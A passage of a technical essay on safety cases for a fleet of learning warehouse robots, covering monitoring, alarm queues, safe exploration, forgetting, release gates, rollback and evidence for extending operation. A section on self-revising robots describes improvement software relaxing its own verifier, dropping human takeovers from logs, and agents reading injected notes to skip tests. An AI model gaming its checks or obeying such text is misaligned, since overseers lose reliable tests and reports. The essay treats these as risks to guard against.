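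| Response | Trigger | Effect on the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Several unfamiliar images in a row, or low confidence in an assumption | None, if the case already covers the slower mode |
| Ask a person | A failure score above the threshold | The outcome becomes evidence about the monitor |
| Narrow the domain | Warnings cluster in one aisle, shift or type of box | The claims no longer cover the excluded conditions |
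| Stop learning | Outcome labels or logs are unreliable, or a rise in warnings has no explanation | Engineers suspend approval of further updates |
| Roll back | R reaches 20 after an update, and robots on the old version show no similar rise | The old version's claims apply again once engineers check them against present conditions |
| Ground the fleet | An unsafe demand gets past the guardrail, or someone is seriously injured | Engineers reopen the claims for every robot |

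These steps don't have to happen in order. A dropped box only needs someone to pick it up, but a guardrail failure should ground the whole fleet at once, because all 200 robots have the same guardrail. Grounding it would be expensive, but if the safety case is right, a failure should happen only about once every 12.5 years.

Comparing robots on the old and new versions helps distinguish a bad update from a change in the warehouse. If both groups get worse, a rollback won't help, and the operator should narrow the domain or lower speeds. Rolling back is also the wrong response if the update fixed a more dangerous problem than the one it introduced.

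In both of its restricted modes, the nuclear robot ignores its operator's commands so that nobody can override the protection. That would go too far in a warehouse, where people must always be able to stop a robot or move it off someone. The rule for the guardrail's margins works better here too, letting people make a robot more cautious immediately but requiring approval to reverse that.

The safety case has to reflect these decisions. In Abeywickrama and colleagues' framework, each monitored claim is linked to its monitor. A claim is reopened when an assumption fails or confidence falls below a set level, such as 95%. Engineers then identify the other claims that depend on it and classify them as valid, invalid or uncertain. They decide which claims need new evidence most urgently, obtain it through proof, simulation or manual review, and record a new version of the argument.

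Suppose a contractor recoats part of the warehouse floor and the robots need more room to stop on it. The monitor reopens the claim about braking distance. The claims about separation distances and night mode depend on it, but the claim about the label reader doesn't. The robots slow down on the new floor within seconds, while engineers may need days to measure braking and revise the argument, so the speed restriction has to come first and should stay until someone approves the revised safety case. Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far built only the part of their framework used before deployment, and they cite research finding that maintaining safety cases is mostly manual, costly and prone to error.

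### When people can't keep up

If each warehouse robot makes 100 picks an hour, the whole fleet makes 20,000 when every robot is working. A false alarm rate of 10%, which is common in the research, would produce about 2,000 false alarms an hour. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 20. If each took two minutes to handle, those 20 would keep one person busy for 40 minutes of every hour.

That looks manageable, but queues grow quickly as spare time runs out. If alarms arrive at random and handling times vary widely, a standard formula gives the average wait as

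wait = handling time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

At 20 alarms an hour, one person is busy two thirds of the time and alarms wait an average of 4 minutes for a response. At 27 alarms an hour, the person is busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises to 18 minutes. If the lights fail and all 200 robots send alarms at once, one person would need more than six hours to reach the last robot.

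Most of the alarms would also be false. One unsafe demand per 10,000 robot-hours is one in a million picks, so even a monitor that raised a false alarm on only 1 in 1,000 picks would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every unsafe demand. People who dismiss hundreds of alarms in a row will probably dismiss a real one too. The operator could measure how often that happens by mixing staged alarms in with the others.

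Zhou and colleagues note that methods for sharing out human attention reduce the demand for supervision but don't ensure that help arrives before danger. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes intervention triggered by a robot's uncertainty as immature. A quick answer can also be wrong, as when Waymo's remote assistant misjudged the school bus in Austin. A robot that asks for help therefore has to be safe while it waits, usually by standing still with its arm folded, clear of the fire exits. If it can't wait safely, the task needs a guardrail or a person beside the robot rather than a remote helper.

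Raising the threshold is the easiest way to reduce frequent alarms, but it can also make the monitor miss more failures. In the calibration example, raising it from 0.62 to 0.74 would halve the limit on false alarms to 5%. If eight of ten staged failures scored above 0.62 but only five scored above 0.74, the monitor would miss five failures instead of two, while the daily report would show fewer interruptions. Zhou and colleagues warn that raising thresholds just to reduce interventions can hide declining safety.

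Raising the threshold is sometimes right, for instance when engineers have improved the monitor and can show that it still catches the same failures. As with any other change to the robot, the operator should test the new threshold on staged failures and get approval from someone whose bonus doesn't depend on throughput. If there are still too many alarms, the operator can instead fix what causes them, hire more people, or run fewer robots at once.

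## Learning from operation and approving updates

When a monitor catches a failed pick, the recording can help train the next policy. Suppose the warehouse's customers start sending clothes in soft plastic bags. The robots run version 8 of the policy, which was trained mostly on cardboard boxes, and they drop one bag in ten. The maker wants version 9 to drop fewer, and the recordings of failed picks show directly what has to change.

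### What robots gain from practice

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence improves a vision-language-action model through practice. A robot attempts a task many times, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. A separate network learns from these attempts to predict how many steps remain until the task is done, treating failed attempts as very far from done. Software uses the predictions to mark each action as good or bad. The model then trains on all the attempts, with the marks as an extra input, and engineers set that input to "good" when the robot is in operation.

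This method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The method still needed a lot of human help. Besides labelling the attempts, experts watched some of them and took over by remote control to correct mistakes. Amin and colleagues found these corrections useful mainly for large mistakes, and note that even experts can't guarantee consistently good corrections.

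Robots can also share practice across a fleet. In *SOP* (Pan et al., 2026), ten two-armed robots restocked shelves, folded laundry and assembled boxes. They sent their attempts to a central computer, which kept training one shared policy and usually returned new weights within seconds or tens of seconds. Each robot switched to the new weights between attempts. After three hours, the policy succeeded in 94% of restocking trials, 96% of laundry trials and 98% of box trials. In a separate restocking experiment, the success rate after three hours was 80.5% with one robot practicing and 92.5% with four.

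The policy learned far more from the robots' own mistakes than from extra demonstrations. With a weaker starting model, 80 more hours of human demonstrations raised success from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. But people again had to take over when a robot was about to fail. Pan and colleagues list the need for human takeovers, or for rewards written for each task, as a limitation. Their speed figures also leave out the time people spent resetting the scene between trials.

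These are large gains, and a few hours of practice might well fix the dropped bags, but the gains are not evidence about injuries. In Amin and colleagues' method, the robot loses one point for each extra step and many for a failure, but none for passing close to a person. This reward favours short paths, including ones that go past someone's head.

Sending out new weights every minute also leaves no time to test them, and the whole fleet needs more than three weeks to collect the evidence for one warehouse update. The maker can use the same training method without continuous delivery by gathering attempts from a few supervised robots, training on them, and freezing the result as version 9.

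### Keeping the trials safe

Some robots have to try untested grips to learn about bags. An expert who can take over is good protection when one robot is working at a table, but not when an arm could hit someone before the expert reacts. Engineers can also restrict what the learning software may try.

One approach gives every run a cost as well as a reward, and trains the policy to

maximise E[total reward] while keeping E[total cost] ≤ d

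where E means the average over many runs and d is a limit that engineers choose. Zhou and colleagues describe several methods of this kind. Constrained Policy Optimization approximately maintains the limit each time it updates the policy, and SafeVLA applies constrained learning to vision-language-action models.

A limit on average cost still permits individual accidents. Suppose engineers score a light touch as 1 and a crushed hand as 1,000, and set the limit d at 0.1 per pick. A policy that touches someone lightly on one pick in ten meets the limit, but so does a policy that crushes a hand once in 10,000 picks, which is twice an hour at the fleet's rate of 20,000 picks an hour. Lowering d makes such accidents rarer without ruling them out. It helps to limit the average cost of the worst 1% of picks as well. That average is 1 for the first policy and 10 for the second, so a limit of 5 would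 reject only the policy that crushes hands. Both limits depend on the scores, so neither accounts for a hazard that nobody thought to score.

Another approach permits a trial only if a model predicts that it will be safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues used this in 2016 to tune the controller of a quadrotor drone, with a Gaussian process, a model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. In the warehouse, engineers might want to know how fast the arm can swing a bag while staying at least 10 centimetres from the shelf. They start at 0.5 metres per second, which they know is safe, and allow a higher speed only if the predicted clearance minus two standard deviations is at least 10 centimetres. For 0.6 metres per second, the model predicts a clearance of 25 centimetres with a standard deviation of 4. That leaves 17 centimetres, so the robot may try it. For 0.8, the model predicts 17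 centimetres with a standard deviation of 8, which leaves only 1 centimetre, so the robot has to wait. If trials at lower speeds then reduce that standard deviation to 3, the margin rises to 11 centimetres and the robot may try 0.8.

A robot can reach a safe position and then be unable to leave it. For example, an arm might reach deep into a shelf without touching anything, grip a bag, and then be unable to withdraw because the bag has swollen against the shelf above. Turchetta and colleagues' 2016 method for step-by-step exploration therefore also checks that the robot can get to each new state safely and can return from it. In the warehouse, engineers would check that the arm can withdraw with a full bag in the gripper before allowing the reach.

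These predictions depend on the robot and its surroundings staying the same. Zhou and colleagues recommend rechecking the cost estimates, the uncertainty and the return paths after every update or change in conditions, and shrinking the permitted region if necessary. If no available trial allows the robot to continue safely, physical exploration has to stop. The robots may then keep dropping bags for another month, which is tolerable.

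### Forgetting how to be safe

A neural network stores all its behaviour in the same weights, so training on bags can change how a robot handles boxes or reacts to people. Reactions to rare events are especially easy to lose. If nobody reached into a robot's tray during the weeks when the training data were collected, the data contain no examples of how to react, and version 9 may react differently when someone does.

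Makers already take some precautions. Pan and colleagues mixed new attempts with older demonstrations, gave each task an equal share of the training examples, and kept new attempts between 20% and 80% of each share. They still regard learning new skills without forgetting old ones as an open question. Amin and colleagues started each round of training from the original pre-trained model instead of the latest version, which they found helped avoid drift over several rounds. Both precautions probably protect common skills better than rare ones. Giving each task an equal share adds no extra weight to the few dangerous moments within a task.

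A more direct method penalises changes to the weights that mattered most before. In its usual form, training minimises

loss on the new data + λ Σ wᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

where θᵢ is one of the network's weights, wᵢ is its estimated importance to earlier behaviour, and λ sets how strongly the old values hold. Josifovski and colleagues (2025) combined a penalty on changes to important weights with limits on average cost, in a method called safe continual domain adaptation. They first trained the policy in varied simulated conditions and then let it adapt on real robots. As Zhou and colleagues report, the robots adapted with less forgetting, and their average costs stayed under control in the conditions tested. This is encouraging, but an average cost can hide a rare, severe accident on a real robot just as it can in the calculation above.

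Coursey and colleagues (2026) found in simulation that reducing forgetting does not reliably preserve safety when conditions keep changing. Stronger penalties on unsafe behaviour could also reduce task success. Reducing forgetting may fall short for at least two reasons. If engineers estimate each weight's importance from ordinary runs, they will underrate the weights that matter only when a hand enters the tray. Behaviour that used to be safe may also have become dangerous. For example, a robot that still brakes as late as it safely could on a clean floor will brake too late on a dusty one.

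The maker therefore needs to test safety directly rather than infer it from a good score on old tasks. Restaging a library of dangerous scenes for every new version would help. These could include a hand in the tray, a technician crouching behind the base, or a child on a site visit. Engineers should also review the correct response for each scene, because a response they labelled safe two years ago may not suit the current floor, load or speed.

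### Accepting an update and releasing it

After training, version 9 drops only one bag in 50 in the maker's own tests. The maker now decides separately whether to use it as the basis for later training and whether to release it. The maker might accept version 9 for its better grip but release it only in a closed test cell until engineers know how it behaves near people. After a near miss, the maker might also release a version that just drives more slowly as a stopgap, without using it for later training.

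Mistakes in accepting an update last longer than mistakes in decisions that move the robot, even though accepting an update looks less dangerous because nothing moves. If version 9 has a hidden fault and the maker trains versions 10 and 11 from it, they may have the fault too.

Software that improves a robot often includes a verifier, which checks each candidate and decides whether to keep it. A verifier can discard hundreds of bad candidates with little effort, but it is part of the system it judges. If it recognises success from camera images, it might count a bag as well placed when the arm has crushed what was inside, and training would then favour crushing. A verifier can also share the policy's errors. Zhou and colleagues want an independent evaluator as well, with test tasks and scoring rules that the improvement software can't read, train on or change. For the warehouse, this could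 be a separate team or an outside firm that has its own test scenes and whose pay doesn't depend on how many updates pass.

A reasonable procedure for version 9 would have six stages:

| Stage | What version 9 does | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility check | Runs on a test computer with the real guardrail, monitor and backup | A changed action scale, slow responses, or a backup that fails from the new arm positions |
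| Old and current conditions | Handles the same simulated and staged scenes as version 8 | New failures in scenes that version 8 handles |
| Reserved test | Handles scenes that its developers have never seen | A result too weak to show that it meets the threshold |
| Shadow running | Proposes actions from live camera images while version 8 controls the robot | A proposal that would injure someone |
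| Small release | Controls ten robots in one area | An unsafe demand |
| Wider release | Controls 50 robots, then all 200 | An unsafe demand, or strong evidence that near misses have risen |

Engineers should compare version 9 with version 8 scene by scene. Suppose version 8 fails 100 of 2,000 scenes and version 9 fails 60. The total is lower, but version 9 may have fixed 65 old failures and introduced 25 new ones. Engineers should examine those 25 first. If the robot reaches towards a person in even one scene where version 8 did not, that failure outweighs all 65 fixes.

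Some systems that Zhou and colleagues describe require every previously successful task to succeed again. That is too strict for a robot whose results vary by chance. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time will fail about 10 of 1,000 scenes that it passed the day before, even if nobody has changed it. Running each scene several times with both versions helps distinguish chance failures from a real decline in performance.

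Shadow running is attractive because it puts nobody at extra risk. With version 9 proposing actions in the background on all 200 robots, the fleet could collect about 15,400 hours of its proposals in a week. However, those proposals would cover only the situations that version 8 gets into. If version 9 proposed reaching deeper into a shelf, the robot would not make the movement, so the cameras would not record the result. Shadow running can reveal a proposal that is immediately dangerous, but not the danger that results from a series of movements that each look harmless.

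That requires version 9 to control real robots. Ten robots work about 770 hours in a week. If they make no unsafe demands in that time, engineers can rule out, with 99.5% confidence, a rate above one per 145 hours, which is about 70 times the fleet's limit. Running 50 robots for a second week brings the total to 4,620 hours and the bound to one per 870 hours. The whole fleet then needs just over three more weeks to reach the required 53,000 hours. The small release mainly protects against gross faults. A policy that averaged one unsafe demand per 100 hours would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting through the first week without one.

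The test cell and the ten-robot trial are also releases, with tight conditions. Someone has to authorise them, and they count towards the year's budget for trial risk. An update that falls outside the plan the maker assessed before sale may also need a new legal assessment.

### A test that may approve nothing

Most training software returns the best candidate policy it has found, however weak the evidence for it. High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, limits the probability of approving a policy whose performance is below a chosen threshold. The method uses one part of the data to choose a candidate and the rest to test it. The test calculates a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. If that bound is below the threshold, the method returns no new policy and the old one stays in service.

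For outcomes between 0 and 1, such as failed and successful picks, a simple version of the bound is

measured average − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of independent test picks and δ is the permitted chance of error. Suppose version 8 succeeds with 90% of bags, engineers set that as the threshold, and δ is 5%. If a candidate succeeds on 92% of 1,000 test picks, the bound is 92 − 3.9 = 88.1%, so the test approves nothing, although the candidate is probably better. With the same success rate on 5,000 picks, the bound is 90.3% and the candidate passes.

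In the original setting, the test data come from the old policy, so nobody has to run the new one. The software weights each recorded run by how much more likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. This works badly for long runs. If the new policy is 10% more likely to take each of 100 actions, the run's weight is 1.1 to the 100th power, or about 13,800. A few such runs then dominate the average, and the bound becomes too loose to be useful. A robot arm may issue hundreds of commands in one pick, so the maker will probably have to collect the test picks by running version 9, first in simulation and then in the test cell.

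The same idea applies to safety. The Seldonian framework, which Thomas and colleagues published in 2019, tests constraints on behaviour and can report that it found no solution. The warehouse's rule for unsafe demands already works this way, because a candidate without enough clean hours doesn't pass. Zhou and colleagues add that the safety threshold has to be absolute, since a candidate can be safer than an unsafe predecessor and still be unsafe. They also caution that the guarantees depend on how well the data cover the conditions of use, and on those conditions staying the same.

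An operator has to accept "no update" as a normal result. In this case, that means sending the bags to human packers for another few weeks. If managers treat every failed test as a delay to work around, engineers will keep testing until something passes.

Reusing the same test set also weakens the test. Suppose the first candidate for version 9 fails 60 of the 2,000 reserved scenes. Engineers study those scenes, gather similar training data, and produce a candidate that fails 10. On 2,000 fresh scenes, the new candidate might fail 45. Most of the apparent gain would then have come from fitting the test set, even though no test scene entered the training data.

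The damage from reusing a test set depends on how much engineers learn from each result. If the evaluator reports only "pass" or "fail", and testing on that set ends with the first pass, engineers learn from a failure only that they need another candidate. They could have listed all their candidates in advance, so the union bound still applies, and ten attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of a wrong approval, keep the total chance within 5%. A detailed report on each failed scene is more helpful for fixing the policy, but those scenes can then no longer serve as an independent test. The maker therefore needs one set of scenes for diagnosis and another for which the evaluator reports only pass or fail. After each release, the reserved scenes can join the diagnostic set, and the evaluator has to make new ones.

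### Experiments with release gates and rollback

Two simulation studies from 2026 measured how well such procedures work. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) retrained the skills of a simulated two-armed robot that puts a peg in a hole. In each of four runs with different random seeds, they damaged three updates by adding random noise to the networks' weights, for a total of 12 damaged updates. A release gate ran the old and new versions 30 times each and admitted the new one if its average reward was no more than 10% below the old one's.

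The gate rejected all 12 damaged updates, which was nearly certain in advance because the researchers had chosen enough noise to push the loss well past 10%. Its rejection of 22.5% of the undamaged updates, ranging from none to half across the four seeds, is more informative. Some of those may really have been worse, since training can go wrong even without added noise. The rule also compares each update only with its predecessor, so a series of slightly worse updates could all pass, a problem known as bio-creep.

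In other runs, every update went into service, and software restored the previous version if the reward fell more than 15% below its recent level. This caught nine of the 12 damaged updates and never triggered on an undamaged one. All three misses came from the same seed, where the losses were between 6% and 13.4%. Qin and colleagues also tried milder damage. At 70% of the original noise level, the rollback rule triggered in five of 12 tests, and at 40% or below it never triggered, because the losses were within the tolerance. An operator who uses a rule like this accepts any decline in reward smaller than the tolerance. In the warehouse, an update that makes a robot pass closer to people might not lower the reward at all.

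The study also shows how a safety score can mislead. Its action filter removed at least 98% of violations on five of six tasks, but only by discarding almost every action, and the robot completed nothing. An approval test therefore has to count completed tasks as well as violations.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tests a longer procedure on a simulated arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Before an update runs, software checks whether the rest of the system can still call it, whether the existing safety rules still cover what it does, whether its behaviour has changed in worrying ways, and whether the robot could still recover if the update failed. The update then goes through isolated tests, shadow running, activation under set conditions, and monitoring with the option of rollback.

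The recovery check is the least obvious of these. Qin and colleagues give the example of an update that makes a robot grip 40% harder and skip an alignment step before grasping. Each grasp stays within the force limit, so it triggers no guardrail. But the rollback procedure relied on that alignment step, so if the update fails, the robot may be unable to safely return to the old version.

The early checks blocked 18 of 24 deliberately faulty updates and let through all 18 good ones. Over six rounds, the researchers compared the full procedure with installing every update at once and with never updating:

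| Approach | Task success in the final round | Unsafe activations in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 65.5% | 0% |
| Install every update at once | 72.9% | 60% |
| Full procedure | 67.4% | 0% |

The reduction in unsafe activations is large and unlikely to be chance. The paper also states that the procedure keeps most of the benefit of updating, but its averages don't support that. Installing every update gained 7.4 percentage points over never updating, while the full procedure gained 1.9, about a quarter as much. The results varied a lot between runs, so the true share could be higher or lower. Losing that much of the benefit could still be worth accepting for a robot near people, but managers should expect it.

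Shadow running revealed 40% of the faults found before activation, including every case of a robot retrying erratically. The isolated tests had missed those because they lacked live timing. After activation, the researchers added sensor noise, delays and shifted objects, and rollback restored safe operation in about 80% of attempts. A robot therefore needs another safe response for when rollback fails, such as stopping with its arm folded.

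Both studies are better evidence about the logic of a release procedure than about how often it would fail in a warehouse. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, the researchers designed the faults to break what their checks look for, but real training can go wrong in ways that no check covers. The simulator can also restore an arm to an earlier position instantly, while a real arm may be wedged against a shelf with a bag in its gripper. Neither study involved people or a fleet. There is also little evidence about release controls for machine learning in general. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, audit records, release gates and similar controls. They found many designs and prototypes but fewer tests in realistic production settings.

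The warehouse should still use these stages, since most of them are a small burden compared with an injury. But it has no measurement of how often they let a dangerous update through, so they can't replace the guardrail or the hours slowly accumulated on real robots.

### What rollback cannot undo

Suppose version 9 passes every test and goes to all 200 robots. Three weeks later, unsafe demands have clearly risen, so the operator orders a return to version 8. The software reverts within minutes, but much else that changed does not.

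Going back to version 8 doesn't undo any injuries version 9 caused. If version 9 jerked heavy bags off the shelves, it may also have loosened the arms' joints, and version 8 has never run on loose joints. Zhou and colleagues note that restoring an earlier policy can't reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction. Version 8 also still drops one bag in ten, and there are more bags now. Before the robots go back to work, engineers need to check version 8 against the current hardware and mix of goods, starting with braking, reach and grip force.

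Restoring an old version of the software can also leave parts of it behind. When Qin and colleagues did this in their peg experiment, the record of its best past score didn't always return with it, so the program could keep comparing new candidates with a version that was no longer there. A warehouse robot has much more data that can be mismatched in this way, including stored maps, skill libraries, calibration settings and alarm thresholds adjusted for version 9. The maker should save all of these together under one version number and practise restoring them on a few robots before it needs to.

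When a policy version is withdrawn, its training data are easy to overlook. The maker's data store now holds three weeks of recordings from version 9, including attempts that a success detector may have labelled wrongly. If version 10 trains on them, it can have the same fault. Restarting from the original pre-trained model, as Amin and colleagues do, removes version 9's weights but not its data. Every recording therefore needs a label for the policy version that produced it, so that engineers can find and recheck those recordings after a withdrawal. They shouldn't simply delete them, because recordings of version 9's unsafe demands are some of the best test scenes the maker will get.

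### Robots that revise how they learn

In the approaches described so far, people design the training method, and the robot's experience changes only the policy. Some research systems also revise the method. In ENPIRE, for example, coding agents use the results of robot trials to rewrite the training code. Zhou and colleagues define physical recursive self-improvement as a robot using physical experience to make lasting changes to both how it does tasks and how it improves, so that later improvement becomes more effective.

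Zhou and colleagues grade systems from level 0 to level 5. Level 0 covers robots that keep no changes of their own and robots whose lasting changes depend on people intervening or labelling results. By that rule, the systems that Amin and Pan and their colleagues built would be at level 0, despite their impressive results. A robot at level 1 improves its own performance on one task, and a robot at level 2 also revises its way of improving. Levels 3 and 4 match levels 1 and 2, except that the gains carry over to other tasks. Level 5 requires independent evidence that each revision of the method improves later learning. They conclude that no system they surveyed has demonstrated this.

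It is hard to show that a revised training method is better, because a robot can improve faster for other reasons. Suppose one method raises success from 80% to 85%, and a revised method then raises it to 91%. The larger second gain could be due to starting with a more capable robot and more data. A fair test would start both methods from the same robot at 80% success, with the same data, number of trials and safety rules, and compare the resulting robots on several tasks. ENPIRE's pin-insertion experiment trained and tested on the same task, so it could not show a gain across tasks even if the revised code was better.

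The most worrying revision for safety is one to the verifier. Suppose the software relaxes a check for contact with the shelf because the check rejects many fast candidates. More updates then pass and picks per hour rise, but the arms hit shelves, and perhaps hands, more often. This still counts as an improvement under the new verifier's standard. Zhou and colleagues therefore want the independent evaluator to judge any change to the verifier by comparing the robots that the old and new verifiers would keep.

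If the improvement software leaves human takeovers out of its log, a policy that repeatedly needed them will look safe on its own. An agent that reads logs or edits code can also encounter text that it could follow as an instruction, such as a note in an error message to skip a slow test. Nothing it reads should give it permission to change the safety requirements or disable a stop.

Formal proof offers some protection in narrow cases. Fulton and Platzer (2019) revise a system's models and control rules together with their safety proofs, and discard models that observations contradict. Their result holds only if an accurate model is among the candidates, and it doesn't extend to arbitrary changes in how a robot learns. Zhou and colleagues list that extension as an open problem.

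For the warehouse, the training method and the verifier should be on the list of parts that may change only with approval, and the trials a new method needs should count against the trial budget. The safety requirements, the reserved tests and the means of stopping the robots should stay out of the software's reach. A fleet under these limits could still meet Zhou and colleagues' definition of recursive self-improvement. The definition requires the system itself to choose which updates it keeps, but they treat permission to operate physically as a separate safety decision, so people could still decide which versions may move a real arm.

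## Extending the robot to new places and tasks

A robot can meet new dangers without any change to its software. Suppose the warehouse fleet has worked only at night, among trained staff, and the owner wants to run it by day too, when customers and school groups tour the building. A manager could make this change by editing a timetable, and because the robots' policy stays the same, nothing would trigger the tests that come before an update. The operator therefore needs a separate approval for every extension of the operating domain, including those that look like scheduling.

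Engineers should also extend the robot and update its policy at different times, so that they can tell which change caused any rise in unsafe demands. It is better to extend the robot to a new place or task with a policy that has already passed its overnight tests.

### What a good record leaves out

A fleet's injury rate is an average over the situations it meets:

overall rate = sum of (share of hours in each situation × injury rate in that situation)

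There are no visitors at night, so the night record can't be used to estimate the injury rate around visitors. Suppose visitors are near the robots in 5% of daytime hours, and the robots are 100 times as likely to injure someone in those hours as in hours without visitors. The daytime injury rate is then (0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × 100) = 5.95 times the night rate.

The car safety standard ISO 21448 uses the term "triggering conditions" for circumstances that expose a weakness in a system. Engineers try to find these and either fix the weakness or keep the system away from them. Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no numerical test for whether few enough unknown ones remain. A new setting may contain many that the old one never did, so it makes sense to start by listing the differences:

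| | Night shift | Day shift with visitors | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Trained adults in reflective vests | Children, wheelchair users, people who walk up to a robot to film it | Detection and stopping with dummies of different sizes |
| Objects | Boxes, pallets, trolleys | Pushchairs, umbrellas, dropped toys | Whether the scanners pick up low and thin objects |
| Weather and light | Closed doors, steady lighting | Open doors, low sun, rain blowing in | Cameras and scanners in glare |
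| Floor | Dry and swept | Wet footprints, spilled drinks | Braking on a wet floor |
| Task | Carry boxes along quiet aisles | Carry boxes and wait for tour groups | Whether a waiting robot blocks an exit |
| Robot body | Cool motors, full batteries | Warm motors after a night's work | Braking at the end of a double shift |

Some dangers come from combinations of conditions, such as a child running across a wet floor in low sun. Guides and cleaners who work the day shift will know of others. The list will still be incomplete, so the operator also needs a way to limit the harm from dangers it leaves out.

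### Conservative Bayesian inference

In Bayesian inference, engineers start with a prior, which assigns probabilities to how dangerous the robots might be, based on what they believe before the first tour. They then revise it as evidence arrives. Choosing the prior is the hard part, because engineers may have good reasons to be fairly confident that the robots will be safe around visitors, but no idea how dangerous the robots would be if that turned out to be wrong. Many people fill in the rest of the prior with a mathematically convenient curve. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that this adds unjustified assumptions and can make the result dangerously optimistic when failures are rare or absent.

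In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only what they can defend, such as 82% confidence that the policy meets its limit around visitors. They then use whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable answer.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, apply this to a fleet that grows in stages. They don't try to prove a tiny accident rate, which would take far too long. They ask how likely the fleet is to get through a limited period without a mishap, given that it has got through an earlier period without one. If q is the unknown chance of a mishap in any one hour, then after T hours without a mishap

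chance of no mishap in the next F hours = E[(1 − q)^(T+F)] / E[(1 − q)^T]

where E means the average over the prior. This is just the chance of surviving both periods divided by the chance of surviving the first.

To find the worst case, let P be the prior confidence that q is so small that it hardly matters over these periods. The remaining probability, 1 − P, could be spread over any larger values of q. The least favourable prior puts all of it on a single value, a result that *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) also uses. If s is the chance that a policy this bad would survive the first T hours, and k is F/T, the formula becomes

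[P + (1 − P)s^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P)s]

and engineers look for the value of s that makes it smallest.

### Widening exposure in steps

In the warehouse example, a mishap is an unsafe demand near a visitor. Suppose the robots have worked 50 hours around visitors without a mishap, and the operator wants to allow 50 more. A policy that made an unsafe demand every hour would almost certainly have been caught already, while one that made an unsafe demand every 5,000 hours would probably get through the next 50 hours without a mishap. The worst case is a policy between these two that makes an unsafe demand about every 68 hours.

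A policy that bad has a 47.5% chance of getting through the first 50 hours without making an unsafe demand. If the operator initially thought there was an 18% chance that the policy was bad, that chance falls to 0.18 × 0.475 / (0.82 + 0.18 × 0.475), or 9.4%, after 50 clean hours. A bad policy has a 52.5% chance of making an unsafe demand in the next 50 hours, so the overall chance of one is 9.4% × 52.5%, or about 5%. The operator can therefore be 95% confident of another 50 clean hours.

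Only the ratio of future to past hours matters, so each clean period supports another as long as everything before it:

| Clean hours so far | Next step | Chance of an unsafe demand if the policy may be bad | Extra chance from a policy exactly at its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 hours | About 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 100 hours | About 5% | 1% |
| 200 | 200 hours | About 5% | 2% |
| 400 | 400 hours | About 5% | 4% |

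The last column is there because even an acceptable policy may make one unsafe demand per 10,000 hours. The risks also add up. After the first 50 clean hours, a bad policy has up to about a 14% chance, not 5%, of making an unsafe demand somewhere in the four steps. An operator who cares about the whole extension should set a limit for all the steps together.

The length of the next step depends heavily on prior confidence. By Bishop and colleagues' figures, prior confidence of 72% supports a step half as long as the clean record, 88% supports one twice as long, and 92% supports one five times as long. To be 95% confident of a period a hundred times as long, engineers need to be about 95% confident at the outset, so the clean hours add almost nothing. Prior confidence can also be badly misplaced. The early Space Shuttle software was expensive to develop and check, yet it had a 1 in 67 chance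 per flight of failing to start properly.

Growth also uses up the permitted hours faster. If k is 5 and the number of robots stays constant, one clean year supports five more. If robots join at a steady rate, total hours grow with the square of time. The clean record after t years and the further period h then satisfy (t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so

h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t

and one clean year supports only about 1.45 more. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years and then ten more join each month, which cuts the period of 95% confidence to 10 months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

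### When the new setting is different in kind

All this assumes that q is the same in the past and the future. Bishop and colleagues require the conditions in both periods to come from the same distribution, and warn against using summer driving to predict winter. The fleet collects 1,000 clean hours in five hours of night work. If the operator used those hours as T, the formula would appear to support 1,000 hours among visitors, even though no robot had yet worked around visitors.

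The formula also assumes that hours are independent, but 50 hours with one polite tour party provide less evidence than 50 hours with many different ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that assuming independence can give the most optimistic answer compatible with an assessor's beliefs. Under more cautious assumptions, confidence rises at first as failure-free tests accumulate but eventually falls, perhaps because a very long run without failures suggests that the tests repeat the same easy conditions.

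Evidence from an old setting can still count in part if there is good reason to think the new setting is no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an automated car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city, with the same software. Assessors are 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season. They are also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they can be 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving raises confidence by smaller and smaller amounts.

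The warehouse is changing in the opposite direction, from an easier setting to a harder one. Nobody could reasonably be 90% confident that an aisle with schoolchildren is no worse than one without. The method would suit a fleet that had worked among visitors and was moving to night shifts without them. It also covers only changes of setting, since Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

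Early in an extension, most of the risk comes from the possibility that the safety argument is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, bound the risk by

p × q_L + (1 − p) × q_H

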